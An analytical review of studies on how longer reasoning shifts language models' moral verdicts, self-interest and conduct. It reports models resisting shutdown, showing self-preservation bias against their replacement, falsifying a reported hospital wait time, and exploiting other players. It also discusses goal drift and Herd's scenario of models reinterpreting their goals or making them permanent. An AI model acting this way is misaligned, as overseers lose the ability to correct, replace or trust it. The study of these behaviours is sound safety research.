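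Models allowed to reason longer don't necessarily do so. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 23 reasoning settings, in 1.35 million separate requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 8,000 tokens used a median of seven. Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort used a median of 191, or about a minute of human thought. The highest median at any setting was 928 tokens, for a Gemini model.

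This is direct evidence about premise 4, that machines may reflect well past the point where people stop. The models had room for far more reasoning but stopped almost at once. However, the dilemmas were well known and the requests were for ratings or short answers, so a model might reason for longer about a harder question.

Most of the effect of reasoning on a model's answers may also come from the first few hundred tokens. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern for answers about self-interest, with budgets of up to 4,096 tokens. But a plateau between 256 and 4,096 tokens is weak evidence about what happens at a million.

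### Value profiles

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that reasoning reliably changes the values a model expresses. They used a scheme from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts human values into ten types and arranges them in a circle. Neighboring values tend to go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle has four regions:

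- self-enhancement: power and achievement
- self-transcendence, its opposite: universalism (concern for everyone) and benevolence (concern for people close to oneself)
- openness to change: self-direction and stimulation
- conservation, its opposite: security, conformity and tradition

Hedonism, the tenth value, falls between openness and self-enhancement. Conservation here means keeping order and custom, and has nothing to do with the environment.

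Zhang and colleagues took 242 questions about religion, politics, economics and society from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. They put each question to the models in 625 contexts that varied factors such as economic pressure and social norms, and converted the answers into a score for each value. To test the effect of reasoning, they compared the models' direct answers with their answers when they added "Let's think step by step" after the question.

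Step-by-step answers scored higher on hedonism (by 0.056) and achievement (by 0.047), and Zhang and colleagues describe the overall shift as one toward self-enhancement and conservation. These changes are small compared with the effect of a targeted prompt, which raised one model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85 on the same scale. The description also slightly overstates the shift, because power is a central self-enhancement value and its score fell by 0.014. Reasoning also made the models less sensitive to most of the contexts. Sensitivity to economic circumstances, norms and hierarchy fell by 10 to 14 percent, although sensitivity to risk rose by 13 percent.

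The four models that Zhang and colleagues show in detail are GPT-3.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Llama2-13B-Chat and Qwen3-8B-Base. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama2-13B-Chat date from 2023, and Qwen3-8B-Base is a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Asking such models to think step by step is quite different from switching on reasoning in a model that was trained to reason.

The two studies can both be right, because one measures verdicts and the other measures average scores. A verdict changes only when a model switches between yes and no, but small changes across many answers can shift an average. If reasoning made a model very slightly more favorable to achievement on every question, its profile would shift but almost none of its verdicts would change. The questions also differ. Madur points out that models' training data includes a great deal about what to say on the trolley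 problem. A few sentences of reasoning are unlikely to change a memorized answer. Survey questions about work or religion have no such standard answer.

### Which way reasoning pushes

Huang's study helps connect these results because it measures how strongly a model favors one side as well as which side it picks. Huang had models rate the two options in each dilemma on many different scales, and combined the ratings into a stance from −1 (follow the moral rule) to +1 (do whatever has the best balance of costs and benefits). The table gives averages over the dilemmas, with each model at the highest reasoning setting tested for it.

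| Model | Stance without reasoning | Stance at highest setting | Median reasoning (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.04 | +0.03 | 191 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.07 | +0.06 | 656 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 639 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.04 | +0.14 | 161 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.13 | +0.32 | 229 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.11 | +0.08 | 65 |

The GPT models moved toward cost-benefit answers and the Claude models stayed where they were, although the Claude models reasoned at least as much as most of the GPT models. So the direction seems to depend on how the developer trained the model, and these results show no sign that reasoning itself leads to a particular conclusion. Some individual verdicts reversed. On one medical dilemma, GPT-5.4 mini went from −0.28 to +0.66.

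Other researchers have asked whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian, as Greene's theory predicts for people. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), Himmelreich repeated the test with four OpenAI models and four wordings. On the original wording of the standard trolley problem, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in only 14 percent of its answers. When Himmelreich described the case in full, this rose to 100 percent. GPT-4o had mostly refused or evaded the question, and once it answered, it agreed with the reasoning models.

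The footbridge case gives the hypothesis more support. With the case fully described, the reasoning model o3-mini endorsed pushing the stranger in 71 percent of answers and o3 did so in 43 percent, while the two models without reasoning never did. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) similarly found more consequentialist rationales in six reasoning models than in their closest counterparts without reasoning. But these comparisons are between different models, so the reasoning models' extra training could explain the difference, rather than the reasoning itself. Himmelreich also found that the share of utilitarian answers GPT-4o gave to one unchanged question fell from 30 to 14 percent in nine days, a larger shift than any of the verdict-change rates in Madur's experiment.

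### Verdicts and justifications

A model's answer can change without its view changing. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" whether Huang asked if it approved of an action or if it opposed the action. Reasoning removed most of this bias, which must have changed many yes-or-no answers, but the model's average stance moved only from +0.06 to +0.02. Some of the verdict changes in other experiments may also not reflect a changed view.

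Reasoning can also correct a factual oversight. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a girl playing safely in ankle-deep seawater while a camera lies in the same water. A robot must choose which to deal with first. Across 285 such prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning attended to the safe person or animal first in 31 percent of its answers. This fell to 6 percent at low reasoning effort and 2.5 percent at maximum effort. Four human raters never put the person or animal first. A model can make this change without altering the value it places on children, because it only has to recognize that the girl is in no danger.

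Li and colleagues also edited the models' written reasoning to see what affected the choice. Inserting a general rule that people or animals come before property raised the share of answers favoring the safe person or animal by 19 to 38 percentage points, while factual reminders lowered it by 0.7 to 5.2 points. Three Qwen models had written versions of the rule unprompted, and neutralizing those versions lowered the share by roughly 10 to 15 points. The written reasoning therefore influenced the verdict in these cases, and the general rule had a much larger effect than the facts.

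The length of reasoning is a poor guide to its effect on a model's verdicts. Switching on reasoning made Qwen3.5-27B less likely overall to favor the safe person or animal. But on eight scenes where that choice was especially common, the model made it in 66 percent of answers after complete reasoning, and in only 28 to 38 percent when Li and colleagues cut the same reasoning off after 64 to 256 tokens. In those scenes, the later part of the reasoning apparently led the model away from the better comparison of risks.

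Other evidence suggests that models often settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that researchers can predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it writes any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to push the model toward a wrong answer, it sometimes produced made-up reasons for that answer. People do something similar in the choice-blindness experiments. However, the result concerns reasoning in general rather than moral reasoning in particular. A model could also start with a tentative answer and still revise it.

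*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models switch between ethical frameworks from one reasoning step to the next, even when their final answers stay the same. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests an explanation it calls moral ventriloquism, in which training teaches models to use the language of moral principle without the deliberation that would normally produce it. A model that has learned several ways to defend a verdict can easily switch between them without changing the verdict.

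On balance, short reasoning about well-known dilemmas mostly changes a model's justification rather than its verdict. The verdict changes more often when the model has overlooked a fact, when the answer format distorted its first response, or when a new principle enters the reasoning. These results don't show a model adopting a new goal for its own sake.

The human results look broadly similar. People usually keep their first decision whatever reasons they read, and a few extra seconds have about as much effect as a few minutes. Most verdicts from both models and people stay the same after a little more thought, as we'd expect if most of the questions are easy or familiar. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that models and people would also behave alike after much longer reflection.

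More reasoning may even bring models closer to conventional answers. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested 12 older open models on four sets of moral questions with expected answers. Asking for reasons before the verdict raised accuracy in every family of models. Accuracy meant giving the expected answer, so a model that reasoned its way to an unusual but better view would have been marked wrong.

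### Testing much longer reflection

No one seems to have published an experiment that measures moral verdicts after tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning about a single question. The closest is probably *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), in which models repeatedly modified themselves in 54 runs, some of more than 100 rounds. Their stated values stayed largely stable, and no model developed a value favoring deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm. But many rounds of revision can involve very little reflection. In GPT-4o's long runs, a blind judge couldn't tell the successive changes apart, so the model may have been repeating itself.

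A better experiment would start with questions that have no famous answer, including some about what matters for its own sake, such as how much an animal's suffering counts compared with a person's. It would then assign separate runs of one model at random to different amounts of reasoning:

1. Some runs answer after 1,000 tokens, and others after 30,000, a million or ten million, with the software saving notes between stretches.
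2. A comparison group spends the same number of tokens on an unrelated subject before answering.
3. Another group answers repeatedly without further reasoning, which measures how much the answers vary by chance.
4. Every run states its view in its own words and in several question formats, and graders who don't know how long it reasoned compare the answers.

The second group matters because a very long context might change a model's answers whatever it contains. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) used a similar control on a small scale. Models that tended to act against their own moral judgment either thought about what was at stake or restated the situation without evaluating it, each within 512 tokens. Thinking about the stakes moved their actions further toward their judgments than restating did.

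The hardest part would be getting the model to keep reasoning. Left alone, it would probably stop after a few hundred tokens, and repeatedly telling it to continue may suggest to it that its answer is wrong. With no proof checker to catch bad results, the model might change its view just to satisfy the researcher. The researcher could reduce this risk by asking for the best case for the current view as often as the best case against it, and by running some sessions without encouragement. Those sessions would also show when the model stops on its own, which is the information most needed to assess premise 4.

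Such an experiment is affordable. At Fable 5.2's prices, a million-token run with summaries between stretches of reasoning costs about $47, so a hundred such runs would cost less than $5,000. Madur's whole experiment cost about $30. A hundred runs would also help detect rare changes in a model's verdict.

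## Experiments on reasoning length and models' self-interest and conduct

A model can give the same verdict on every trolley problem and still behave differently when the question concerns its own shutdown or when breaking a rule would bring a reward. Longer reasoning made models sound or act more self-interested in some experiments of this kind and less so in others.

### Willingness to be turned off

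Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In some experiments, they told the model how much to reason, using phrases such as "think harder" together with a token budget. In others, they did not specify a length, collected five answers to each question, and compared the answers that followed short and long reasoning.

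Their simplest task was counting. The prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds a riddle about a 61 percent probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85 to 90 percent as it reasoned for longer. In its written reasoning, the model often reached the simple answer and then went back to the riddle.

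DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent when the prompt contained five such distractions, but only when the model chose its own reasoning length. A confused model probably writes more, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the mistakes. Studies of people who happen to think for a long time have the same problem. The result for Opus 4 is more convincing because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Long reasoning caused no such drop on ordinary arithmetic tests. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that some training methods produce models that can't keep a long chain of reasoning coherent, and that these models do better with short reasoning even on hard problems.

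Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of safety questions, including one on survival. A typical question in that set is whether the model is okay with its developers' decision to unplug it after building a better assistant. As reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent. For OpenAI's o3 it rose from 72 to 76 percent, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71 or 72 percent.

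The fall for Sonnet 4 is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the other results on the safety questions were flat or noisy, and Gema and colleagues focused on the survival questions because the pattern there was clear. Picking out the clearest of many results tends to exaggerate it. Both of Sonnet 4's figures are also fairly close to 50 percent, the expected score for picking between two answers at random.

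The change in what Sonnet 4 wrote is easier to see. Without reasoning, it tended to dismiss the question with lines like "I don't have a sense of self-preservation or fear of discontinuation". With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it wrote of "a deep reluctance" to lose the ability to help people, and often raised the question of whether this preference was real or simulated. Longer reasoning might have revealed a preference that the short answers omitted. It might also have given the model more room to write as people do when they think about death, a common subject in human writing. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

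### Old system or new

Sonnet 4 is now several versions out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the survival questions on current models. The closest later test is by Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They had each model advise on the same software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, rather than asking how it felt. The replacement always had the better average test scores, by up to five percentage points. A model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended keeping the old system when playing that system, but switching when playing the replacement.

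More reasoning reduced this bias. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b showed it in 70 percent of scenarios at low reasoning effort, 55 percent at medium and 38 percent at high. Qwen3-8B showed it in 86 percent with reasoning off and 42 percent with reasoning on.

The bias may have little to do with survival. A model that argued for whichever product it represented would get the worst possible score without caring about its own future. Reasoning may simply have made the models less partisan. It may also have helped them notice that they were being tested, a possibility Migliarini and colleagues mention. When they told a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its rate fell from 33 to 20 percent, while the rate for a version without reasoning did not fall. But the 33 percent figure had a standard deviation of about 15 points across runs, so the drop could be due to chance.

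A model that rarely shows the bias can still show poor judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the bias in only 3.5 percent of scenarios, but in a version that used real models' test results, it often agreed to be replaced by models that scored worse than it did.

The two studies had opposite results, but they put different questions to the models. A model asked how it feels can keep examining itself indefinitely. Which of two systems performs better is a question with a fairly definite answer, and a model that reasons carefully is likely to find it.

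### Hiding a disposition and removing it

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan asked the open model Qwen3.5-9B whether it would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. Kaplan used 30 questions, each in six wordings, and counted an answer as aligned only if the model declined. Kaplan also fine-tuned copies of the model, training each one further on 6,000 answers to medical questions. Some of the answers were subtly harmful. The copies trained on enough harmful advice became more self-interested, even though the training data was about medicine.

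The table shows the percentage of aligned answers when Kaplan stopped the reasoning at different lengths.

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Correct advice only | 75% harmful advice | 100% harmful advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84.4 | 63.5 | 44.6 |
| 256 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 73.5 |
| 1,024 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 79.1 |
| 4,096 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

All three copies gave more aligned answers after reasoning. The original model, without fine-tuning, improved by a similar amount, from 83 percent with reasoning off to 96 percent with it on. In the copy with 75 percent harmful advice, 256 tokens of reasoning removed most of the damage, even though the limit usually cut the model off before it had finished.

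But the same copy became self-interested again when Kaplan switched reasoning off, so the disposition was still there. It also gave harmful answers to 42 percent of new medical questions, compared with 2 percent when it reasoned first.

The reasoning overrode the disposition in each answer but didn't remove it, because the model's answers weren't aligned when it had no time to reason. Reasoning doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so each new request starts from the same disposition. Similarly, a man who grew up with a prejudice may correct himself when he has time to think but show it when he is in a hurry. If he corrects himself often enough, he may eventually lose the prejudice, but the model won't lose its disposition unless someone trains it on the corrected answers.

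In the copy with 75 percent harmful advice, the model's reasoning was aligned about 95 percent of the time, as often as its answers were, so it was not reasoning selfishly and then giving respectable answers. The more ordinary danger is that a company might test a model with reasoning on, then shorten or disable the reasoning to save money, and get behavior that did not appear in the test.

The model's reasoning about the question probably explains part of the improvement. But when Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, the gap between the copies fine-tuned on 75 percent harmful advice and those fine-tuned on correct advice still fell from 23 points to 15. The model's own reasoning reduced it to 5. The effect of the dots is less certain than the effect of the reasoning, but it suggests that some of the improvement doesn't depend on thinking about the question. One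 possible explanation is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test this.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation for why several families of models became more honest after reasoning when honesty had a downside. The written reasoning often predicted the model's final choice poorly, so its content can't fully explain the change. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers are a more stable default for these models, and that producing more text tends to move a model toward that default.

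### Acting on one's own judgment

A model may also identify the right action and not take it. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson asked small open models what someone should do in a situation, and then put the models in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The hospital will receive a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, if the reported figure is below 30. OLMo-3 answered that Dana should report 38 minutes. When the prompt cast it as Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

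Before acting, the models either thought about the stakes or only restated the situation. Both tasks had the same 512-token limit, so any difference should reflect what the model thought about and not just the delay. Relative to restating, thinking about the stakes lowered the probability of the wrong choice by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 35 points in Meta's Llama-3.1. The two figures aren't directly comparable because OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit only 8 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for Llama-3.1.

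Much of this benefit may come from simple reminders. In OLMo-3, adding a sentence that named the relevant moral rule to the restatement had about a third of the effect of full deliberation. Longer reasoning had no consistent further effect. When Reblitz-Richardson let OLMo-3 use 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios, 12 decisions stayed the same, and the other four changed in different directions.

In most of these scenarios, following the rule was also the least harmful choice. Reblitz-Richardson therefore had Claude and GPT write a separate set, and kept 264 scenarios in which following a written approval procedure would let an absent person suffer a loss. The agent could prevent the loss by openly breaking the procedure, and would gain nothing by doing so. gpt-oss-20b broke the rule to protect the person in 54 percent of the scenarios without reasoning and in 25 percent after reasoning. In 42 of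 the 44 cases where it switched directly between breaking and following the rule, it switched to following it. Reblitz-Richardson also answered ten of these scenarios and chose to break the rule in nine.

So deliberation made the model more likely to follow a stated rule, whether or not the rule protected anyone. This fits the earlier finding that inserting a general principle into a model's reasoning affected its choice far more than inserting facts did. The result also makes it risky to generalize that more reasoning produces better conduct, even for models that usually behave better after reasoning.

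### Profit and cooperation

Other tests of conduct have equally mixed results. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment, with ten trials per condition, in which an instruction to pursue profit made OpenAI's o4-mini about 20 percentage points more permissive at low and default reasoning effort, but only 3 points at high effort. Of the four other models tested, those that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every level of effort.

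Reasoning models have cooperated less than models without reasoning in public goods games, in which a group gains most if everyone contributes but each player gains by keeping its own money. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models took advantage of other players much more often than older models without reasoning, which almost never did. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 earned more than GPT-4o in mixed groups by contributing less and benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions. The groups' total earnings fell as the share of reasoning models rose.

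These two papers compare different models, so differences in training, rather than reasoning, may explain the results. Still, the direction of the results isn't surprising. A player who works out the payoffs of such a game will notice that keeping the money earns more, and a model that treats the game as a puzzle about maximizing its score may take that as the answer. A model that reasons about whether to falsify a waiting time is more likely to think of the rule against lying.

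### Long activity

A system can also work for a long time without thinking for long about any one question. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to an assigned goal over many actions. The models managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to care about the environment. GPT-4o-mini gradually drifted from its goal, but the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

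The newer models did less well when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. Some of the others apparently recognized the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the models to use the whole budget. To me it looks more like a failure to finish the task than a change of goal.

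A model's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers told it to minimize emissions instead. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version with reasoning usually switched. In this case, reasoning helped the model notice the change in its instructions.

These experiments tested whether models would stick to an assigned goal as the record of their past actions grew. None of the models was reconsidering what to value. Drifting from an assigned goal also isn't necessarily a moral failure. In a second simulation, the goal was to treat insured hospital patients first, and a model counted as drifting if it gave priority to the sickest patients instead.

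The experiments are relevant to long reflection in one respect. A machine that thought about its values for a million words would have to read its own earlier notes, which might make it favor the views it had already written down. This influence could keep its values stable or preserve an early mistake, and a test that only counts reasoning tokens wouldn't distinguish it from the effect of thinking. Simulations with dozens of steps can't show how strong the influence would be after thousands.

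### Length, training or the question

Length alone can't explain the direction of these changes. On the same survival questions, longer reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 less willing to be turned off and o3 slightly more willing, while R1 barely changed. Differences in training are the obvious explanation, but the developers haven't published enough to show which ones matter. Kaplan's copies provide clearer evidence because they differed only in how much of their medical training was harmful. Reasoning improved all of them, but the copy trained entirely on harmful advice still did much worse than the others.

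The effect of more reasoning also depends on the question, even within one model. More reasoning made gpt-oss-20b less biased toward whichever system it represented, but also less willing to break a rule to protect someone. Both changes are consistent with a model that reasons toward an explicit standard in the prompt, such as a test score or a written procedure. Survival questions provide no such standard, which may be why more reasoning shifted different models' answers in different directions.

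Length seems to matter more for how far a model's answers move, and much of the movement comes early. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that when a model is asked to do something harmful, its internal activity at the start of its reasoning already strongly indicates whether it will refuse, and the later reasoning often has little influence. One exception is gpt-oss-20b, whose bias kept falling up to the highest effort setting. Li and colleagues also found no universal relationship between a model's reasoning effort and its choices between protecting people and protecting property.

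Longer reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean more reflection in the human sense. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested whether larger reasoning budgets reduce cognitive biases, as they should if written reasoning works like careful human deliberation. The results cast doubt on that comparison.

On balance, training and the question asked determine the direction of change, at least for reasoning of up to about 16,000 tokens. It would therefore be a mistake to extrapolate Sonnet 4's growing reluctance to be turned off, or Qwen's growing restraint, to a million tokens. In Kaplan's data, the answers that hit the token limit looked somewhat more self-interested than those the model finished on its own, which is a weak reason to doubt that Qwen's trend would continue. The difference could be chance, however, and harder questions may have taken longer.

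## Whether machine reflection would resemble human reflection

No one has followed a model through a million words of reflection on its values, so predictions about what it would conclude depend heavily on whether it would reflect the way people do. The case for thinking so starts from how developers build language models:

- Models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which includes people arguing about right and wrong and changing their minds.
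- Learning to predict this writing teaches a model how people reflect.
- A model that reflects on its own values will use the methods it has learned.
- The same methods, applied to similar starting values, lead to similar conclusions.

Nobody disputes where models get their training text, but each of the other claims is open to doubt.

### What models learn from human writing

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* compares AI training to natural selection, which in a sense built people to spread their genes. When people reflect, they don't adopt that aim. They would rather love a few children than spend all their time in sperm or egg donor clinics. By analogy, a machine that reflected wouldn't adopt its developers' aims either.

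The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the analogy between natural selection and AI training leaves out an important difference. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't make them care about it directly. A language model learns what honesty and harm are before its developers train it to behave well, which Carlsmith thinks makes these concepts more likely to guide its behavior. He accepts that a model could understand honesty perfectly and not care about it.

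The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that when a current language model writes part of a clever plan, the explanation is almost always that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He thinks an AI system that worked more like a brain would write it because it wanted to carry out the plan, and he expects future systems to be like this much more than today's are. If he is right, current models may make machine reflection look more human than it will turn out to be. Both explanations probably apply to reasoning models already, since developers train them to predict text and also reward them for correct answers.

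Human writing is also an incomplete record of reflection. People tend to write down their conclusions and best reasons, and leave out the time they spent going over the same thoughts without progress. Hardly anyone has recorded millions of words of thought about their own values. A model reasoning about eating meat therefore has plenty to imitate for the first few thousand words, and very little after that. So its reflection is most likely to resemble ours at lengths that people often manage, and least likely at the lengths that premise 4 is about, which are well beyond the point where people stop.

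Models may not have fully learned ordinary moral judgment either. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested leading models in three scenarios for four features of coherent judgment, including stability and whether a model's response grew with the stakes. No model had all four features in all three scenarios, and a model could score near the top in one scenario and near the bottom in another. But people also give unstable answers to moral dilemmas, so instability alone doesn't make models unlike humans.

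### Human-like philosophy

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), defines human-like philosophy as the sort of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection. He is mainly interested in how people extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. Someone tests a principle on an odd case, compares the result with her intuition, and revises one or the other. She hopes to reach reflective equilibrium, where her principles and particular judgments fit together without further revision. She may also revise familiar judgments, such as the belief that eating meat is fine.

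Advanced AI systems will face many unfamiliar cases, and Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. People get their rough sense of the difference between persuasion and manipulation from dealing with parents, teachers and advertisers, none of whom could predict how a person would respond to every possible wording of a request. A machine that could predict this might not be able to settle what counts as manipulation by asking the person. It would know that one wording would get a yes and another a no, so its choice of wording would determine the answer.

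Carlsmith says "human-like" rather than "correct" because some of these questions may have no correct answer. Different ways of extending our present moral practices might give different verdicts on using pigs in medical experiments, and there may be no fact about which verdict is right. People might still want a machine to extend those practices in their way, even if they couldn't say exactly what their way is. Teaching a machine to do this might be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. Different people might also endorse different methods, and Carlsmith doesn't try to settle whose method a machine should use.

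Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, since a machine that is better than people at everything will also be better at working out what people would conclude. He is less confident that they will have the disposition. An anthropologist can learn exactly how a village settles its moral disputes and still settle her own differently. A machine might likewise be able to predict how humans would reason about manipulation but reason differently when deciding what to do.

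Training the right disposition is hard partly because moral conclusions can't be checked against later events the way forecasts can. Reflection could also undermine a disposition that developers had successfully trained. Carlsmith imagines an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides after more thought that honesty is misguided or outweighed by something else, and begins to deceive people.

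*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for training models to reason about whatever principles they are given, rather than follow one fixed set. On principles absent from the training, the models' answers won 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons with answers produced by system prompting alone. The improvement extended to medical and financial principles. These results suggest that a model can learn a general habit of applying principles, but they provide little evidence about whether it would keep those principles if it spent a long time questioning them.

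### From subgoals to top-level goals

Seth Herd, who came to AI safety from cognitive neuroscience, thinks ordinary work could lead a model to question its goals. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd imagines a future version of Claude that behaves well, works on long tasks and remembers some of its conclusions. A user asks it to evaluate a product, and it starts by sorting real reviews from fake ones. When it finishes, it asks itself why it was sorting them, and remembers that it needed to compare the product with others because the user asked. Usually it would then deliver the report, but occasionally it might also ask why it does what users ask.

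A model that is good at long tasks has to keep checking what its subgoals are for, and Herd sees no clear boundary that would stop it from checking its top-level goals too. When it does, it will find them vague, because training has given the model a tendency to act helpfully without specifying exactly what it is trying to achieve.

Herd accepts the standard argument that a machine with a clear goal will protect it. But a machine with a vague goal, which it doesn't fully understand, can pursue that goal better by working out what it means. Herd therefore worries mainly that a model will reinterpret its values rather than replace them.

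Hypothetical questions make the result harder to predict. A person whom someone asks for five dollars may wonder what to do the next hundred times it happens. A powerful machine might ask what its goals would require if it ran the world. Its training is unlikely to have covered that situation, so its answer would depend on how the training happened to generalize. Herd thinks its conclusions could range from harmless to disastrous:

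| Starting point | Possible conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Following instructions | To the extent that it has a goal, it is to do what people ask |
| Being helpful, harmless and honest | It should be all three in the way its developers intended |
| Helpfulness | Being helpful just means acting on suggestions in the preceding text, which it can write without any humans |
| Harmlessness | Preventing harm matters most, so it should force people to be safe |
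| The current task | A change of goal might prevent it from finishing, so it should devote itself to this research report |

Herd suggests judging how likely the bad outcomes are by listing the goals that could plausibly explain a model's good behavior and asking whether the intended goal is more likely than all the others together. He suspects that it isn't, though he calls the estimate very inexact. The list itself is weak evidence, because anyone could think of twenty strange motives for a friend's kindness, and the friend would still probably just be kind. The argument needs a reason to think that training often produces unintended goals, and Herd admits that neural networks seem to generalize quite well.

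Herd also thinks reflection could make a model's goals permanent. An agent with several goals can't pursue all of them with maximum effort, and it may realize that its future self could neglect the ones it cares about most. It would then have a reason to rank its goals and protect the most important ones, for example by leaving notes in its memory. Herd compares this to a liquid becoming solid. He once hoped it would happen early enough to preserve the goals developers intended. He now expects that before making its goals permanent, an agent would want to be sure what they were, which would start the questioning again.

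Herd tried this in one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1. With a lot of prompting, the model reasoned about its goals and came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting them. This shows that a model can produce the idea when heavily guided, but not that it would act on it.

### Replies to Herd

A model might look for a deeper goal, find none, conclude that it simply tends to follow instructions, and return to its task. Herd thinks this is possible but unlikely to last, because one day the model's task will be to pursue some goal as well as it can, and it may decide that this requires making the goal permanent. That would be an odd way to understand most requests, since someone who asks for the best possible report on vacuum cleaners doesn't want the writer to care about vacuum cleaners permanently. The conclusion would also have to stay in the model's memory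 to affect its later work.

Training might also make the question moot. A model that stops in the middle of a task to ponder its purpose will usually do worse, so training discourages this. Herd replies that the discouragement fades as the behavior becomes rare, so the model learns to avoid it only just well enough for the situations that came up in training. The same training rewards the model for thinking carefully about what users want and which subgoals to drop.

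A commenter on Herd's essay gives a better version of the objection. People can ask why they get thirsty and whether they want to, but they can't reason their way out of being thirsty. Training may have made a model's tendency to follow instructions just as hard to reason away. If so, a model could reason about a goal for a long time without changing it. The comparison is less reassuring if the goal is vague, though. A thirsty person knows that she needs a drink, but a model that can't give up the goal of being helpful may still change its interpretation of what helping people involves.

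The remaining objection is that a model with decent values would judge them by those same values, and so would endorse them. For example, a model that cares about honesty will probably decide to stay honest. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* makes the same point about an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall. The reasoning should also apply to an AI that values kindness.

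Herd accepts that nice models will tend to choose nice goals, but he thinks human kindness has support that a model lacks. The brain mechanisms behind empathy and social reward keep working while a person reasons, so a kind ten-year-old is unlikely to become a sadist by twenty. A language model might understand kindness well and still decide it isn't one of its real goals. This is a serious reply, but it depends on a model's kindness being easier to argue away than a person's, and nobody knows whether it is.

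*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It trained versions of five models to identify with different things, such as their weights or their goal, using data that contained no preferences or actions. Even so, the versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would end them, compared with only 8 points for versions that identified with their goal. The models often became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with. So a model's view of what it is can affect what it protects, as Herd's argument requires. But the models got these views from training, and a view that a model reached by reasoning might have less effect.

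### Experiments on stepping back

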